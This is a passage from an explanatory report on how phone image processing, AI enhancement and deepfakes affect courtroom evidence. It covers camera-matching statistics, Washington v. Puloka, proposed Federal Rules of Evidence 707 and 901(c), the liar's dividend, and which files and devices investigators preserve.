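Forty comparisons without an error therefore support only a claim that the error rate is below 7.5 percent, and a claim that it is below one in 1,000 needs 3,000 such comparisons. Several photographs from the same two phones are not independent, so it is safer to count pairs of phones. Six phones make 15 pairs, while 3,000 pairs require 78 phones of one model and software version. Even this count overstates the evidence, because pairs that share a phone are not fully independent either. Loison and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on phones other than those used to measure its accuracy, which further raises the number of phones needed.

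The newer findings cast doubt on only some earlier testimony. A 2011 match to a compact camera has no obvious connection with Samsung's diagonal patterns or Apple's portrait noise. Testimony about iPhone portraits and about models known to share artifacts, such as the Galaxy S10, most needs review. If the police still have the phone, an examiner can repeat the test, using raw reference images for a Galaxy S10 or masking Apple's pattern for an iPhone.

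A defence lawyer can ask how many other phones of the same model and software version the examiner compared with the photograph. If the answer is none, the score may be accurate but is weak evidence that this particular phone took the photograph. For a picture of unknown origin, the lawyer can also ask whether a camera took it at all, since generated images matched real phones in the test by Klier and Baier.

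### Enhancement after the event

In *Washington v. Puloka*, the defendant faced murder charges over a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle and claimed self-defence. The defence hired a video editor, who used AI software from Topaz Labs to sharpen a phone video of part of the incident. The enhanced copy had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had estimated at least 15 of every 16 pixels.

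In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced copy, though the original video remained available. *Frye* requires a method to be generally accepted by experts in its field, and forensic video analysts did not generally accept this one. The judge found the software's workings opaque. The copy showed the model's prediction of what the scene should contain. He also thought the copy could confuse the jury and lead to a separate trial about the software.

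*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other judges. It also does not rule out every kind of enhancement. Brightening a whole video with a published formula, for example, does not involve a comparable guess about a face or a weapon.

In their general guidance on enhancement, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence in the United States and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes both expect examiners to work on a copy, keep the original and record each step so that another examiner can repeat it. These requirements are necessary but not sufficient for generative tools, because software with fixed settings and a fixed random seed can turn "mail" into "mall" the same way every time. The examiner also has to show that each detail that matters came from the recording.

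Amped Software, which sells enhancement tools to police, has advised against using AI-enhanced pictures as evidence but accepts their limited use for finding leads. Even a lead can do harm, because an investigator who sharpens a blurred face with AI and runs it through facial recognition may find someone who resembles the generated face rather than the person in the original picture.

In two recent cases outside court, officials shared images that AI enhancement had altered. In September 2025, after the FBI released blurry photographs of the man it was seeking over the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, people online used AI to sharpen them. The results changed his face and clothing, and a Utah sheriff's office shared one before clarifying that it was AI-enhanced. In January 2026, Senator Dick Durbin displayed in the US Senate an AI-enhanced still from a video of federal agents killing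 Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. One of the agents in the still had no head. Durbin's staff did not notice the alteration, probably because the shooting was real and the picture broadly resembled it.

### Processing that nobody chose

The original video in *Puloka* had also been processed, because phones process what they film. A court could still treat the two versions differently, because the phone processed its recording before any dispute arose and in a way that favoured neither side, whereas the defence commissioned the enhancement for trial. The enhanced video also had an earlier version to compare it with.

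These differences help to rule out a motive to deceive, but they do not make the picture accurate. A generative zoom can get a number plate wrong just as an editor's software can, and the owner may not know that it altered the picture. Judges therefore need to consider what a party wants to prove with the picture. A 100x photograph may be good evidence that an aircraft was on a runway but poor evidence of the shape of its engine.

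The usual witness is little help with such details, because someone who was there can honestly say that a photograph looks right without having been able to read the distant plate. On a Pixel 10 Pro, the unprocessed picture that the phone keeps beside the enhanced one is better evidence.

Thomson Reuters describes two bench cards, short guides for judges, that its research institute helped produce. One covers acknowledged AI evidence, which a party presents as AI output, and the other covers unacknowledged AI evidence, which a party presents as having nothing to do with AI. An ordinary phone photograph fits neither description well, because the party offering it is neither disclosing AI nor hiding it, and often nobody in the courtroom knows whether AI was involved.

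At Kyle Rittenhouse's trial in Wisconsin in November 2021, prosecutors wanted to enlarge a video by pinching an iPad's screen. The defence objected that Apple's software might add things that were not in the recording, and the judge expected the prosecution to show that it did not. The prosecutors had no expert at hand, so they played the video without zooming. The objection was probably weak, because ordinary enlargement on a tablet fills in pixels by averaging their neighbours. It would be much stronger against a zoom that uses a diffusion model.

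### The proposed rule on AI output

A committee of the federal judiciary has been considering for three years whether the evidence rules need to change. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the judge who chairs the committee, treats acknowledged AI output and suspected deepfakes as separate problems.

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output offered as evidence without an expert. An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy Rule 702, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers the output on its own. For example, a police officer might run a detector on a photograph and print the result without knowing how the detector works. Under Rule 707, the party offering that printout would have to meet the same reliability requirements that apply to expert testimony.

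The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Its May 2026 redraft would usually require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional cases would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. It would also require notice to the other side.

The draft guidance on the rule would have judges consider whether the system's training data represent the relevant population and whether its developers validated it in circumstances similar to the case. For a detector, judges would have to ask which photographs counted as real. A low false positive rate on pictures from 2015 would not be enough to trust the detector's result on a zoomed photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro.

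The new rule might occasionally apply to photographs themselves. It covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, and it defines AI to include systems that make predictions. An ordinary photograph is not an opinion, but if a party uses a generative zoom to prove what was written on a distant sign, the crucial letters are a model's prediction. A person who made the same prediction from a few blurred pixels would probably have to testify as an expert. The committee has not said whether it would read the rule this way.

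Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the US Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addresses speculative needs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected to the original term "machine-generated", which taken literally covers any computer printout. The redraft's switch to "artificial intelligence" resolves much of that objection but requires a definition of AI.

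Supporters of the rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, because a rule that normally demands an expert would make the practice harder.

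At least one court has dealt with AI-generated evidence without a new rule. In the New York case *Matter of Weber* (2024), a witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a financial calculation. Court staff asked Copilot the same question on three computers and got three different answers. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it may need a *Frye* hearing before admission.

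### The proposed rule on suspected fakes

Under the committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone with knowledge of the scene would ordinarily not be enough to do this, since a good fake can deceive that person too.

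The first step depends on which photographs the judge compares the picture with. A detector's flag might be enough if the comparison is with photographs in general, but not if it is with other zoom photographs. The parties could dispute which comparison is right while agreeing on everything the detector did.

It is also uncertain whether a partly generated photograph is "fabricated". The draft guidance describes a deepfake as an inauthentic item, and an earlier draft that covered evidence "altered or fabricated" by AI was replaced by one that mentions only fabrication. A Pixel's provenance record states that AI edited a 100x zoom, which seems to show that a model made part of the picture. But if the owner claims only that the photograph shows an aircraft at an airport, it may well be authentic under Rule 901. The committee is also considering whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative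 AI. Under the narrower version, a challenge to a night-mode picture could depend on how the phone maker trained its noise-reduction network.

In September 2026 the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the list, which includes missing metadata, unexplained compression, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. Brinsa, a commentator on AI, counts at most two of the eight entries as describing something a person could see or hear in the item itself.

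Missing metadata, extra compression and differences from the original file are useful evidence of fabrication when they are unusual. But any picture sent through a messaging app is likely to have all three. If judges treated each as a separate sign of fabrication, they would count one event, the sending of the picture, three times. They would also be comparing the picture with files straight from a camera, when the right comparison is with genuine pictures sent through the same app.

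The main argument against adopting Rule 901(c) now is that deepfake disputes rarely reach federal courts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges reported that a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Two-thirds of those judges had seen just one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. But the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned, and it did not cover state courts, which hear most family disputes.

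Brinsa describes an informant in Texas who gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the informant's deception became public at a sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. In California, Judge Victoria Kolakowski caught a fake much earlier in the case. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), she concluded that a video of a supposed witness was a deepfake and ended the plaintiffs' lawsuit as a sanction.

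Those in favour of a rule doubt that courts can keep relying on people to notice AI manipulation. The law professor Delfino (2025) argues that witnesses and metadata may not be enough to reveal it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces a similar argument, that the present rules assume judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI who works on provenance, said she did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in future. Her prediction fits the evidence that detectors struggle with processed pictures.

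Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee decided in May not to advance either draft before hearing from technical experts, and the Boston meeting followed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The senior committee that oversees all federal court rules next meets on 5 January 2027.

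### When genuine evidence is called fake

As people learn what AI can do, it becomes easier to deny that a genuine recording is real, an advantage legal writers call the "liar's dividend". In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge rejected this reasoning because it would let any famous person disown anything they had said on video.

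American judges already have ways to deal with unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), another court overturned a judgment for the defendant because a defence lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were fabricated.

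The Canadian Judicial Council takes a similar position in non-binding guidance for judges. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges should not accept a claim of fabrication just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. They should decide based on the rest of the evidence. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

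Phone processing complicates these cases because it can give real support to a claim that a photograph is fake. A defendant could produce a detector's flag, an "Edited with AI tools" label or a failed fingerprint match, all of which can be accurate even when the picture is genuine. A judge who thinks of photographs only as real or fake may give this evidence too much weight. The party offering the photograph needs an expert, or at least a witness who understands the phone, to explain that a night scene can trigger a detector and that merging frames can weaken a fingerprint.

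The opposite mistake is also possible. Jurors who hear that every phone uses AI may dismiss a specific and serious alteration as routine. In both situations, the answer is to ask which part of the picture matters to the case and whether software could have changed it.

### What investigators should preserve

Ball (2026), in *Detecting Deep Fakes*, a guide for lawyers, compares a file's metadata to a chain of custody built into the file. The comparison is useful, but people can edit or delete metadata, so investigators need other material to check it against. Advice for lawyers from FindLaw is to keep the original devices and files and not rely on screenshots. The findings on phone software add several items to that:

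| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The original file, with its metadata and any provenance record | Sending or uploading the picture often removes both and adds compression |
| The phone, with its exact model, software version and shooting mode | Shared artifacts differ between versions of a model and can change with an update |
| Reference images taken before any update, in raw format if possible | A fingerprint built from raw images can avoid the phone's shared pattern |
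| Any less processed version, such as the Pixel's unenhanced zoom picture | It shows which details the enhancement added |
| A hash of each file, calculated on the day of collection | It shows whether anyone has changed the file since |
| The settings and software version used for any later enhancement | Another examiner can repeat the work and compare it with the original |

Investigators need to collect some of this evidence quickly. Apple's digital negatives normally last only 30 days once the user has developed them. Phones can also update themselves, so investigators should disconnect a seized phone from the network before that happens and record its software version. By the time the police collect a phone, it may already run a later version than the one listed in an old photograph's metadata. An examiner would then need other phones of the same model that still run the earlier version.

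Examiners also need access to comparison phones. A police laboratory might collect dozens of one model, but a defence expert rarely can, and the manufacturer's code is unavailable to both. Forensic laboratories could address this by sharing reference images by model and software version, as they share DNA frequency data. The draft guidance on Rule 707 also addresses access by having judges ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators can examine an AI system.

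People who did not expect to go to court are in the weakest position. A tenant who photographed a flooded flat may have sent the pictures to a relative, replaced the phone and kept only the compressed copies. An examiner cannot recover the pictures' missing history from those copies. The tenant can still offer evidence of the flood that does not depend on the pictures, such as a dated message to the landlord, a plumber's invoice or the testimony of a neighbour who saw the water.
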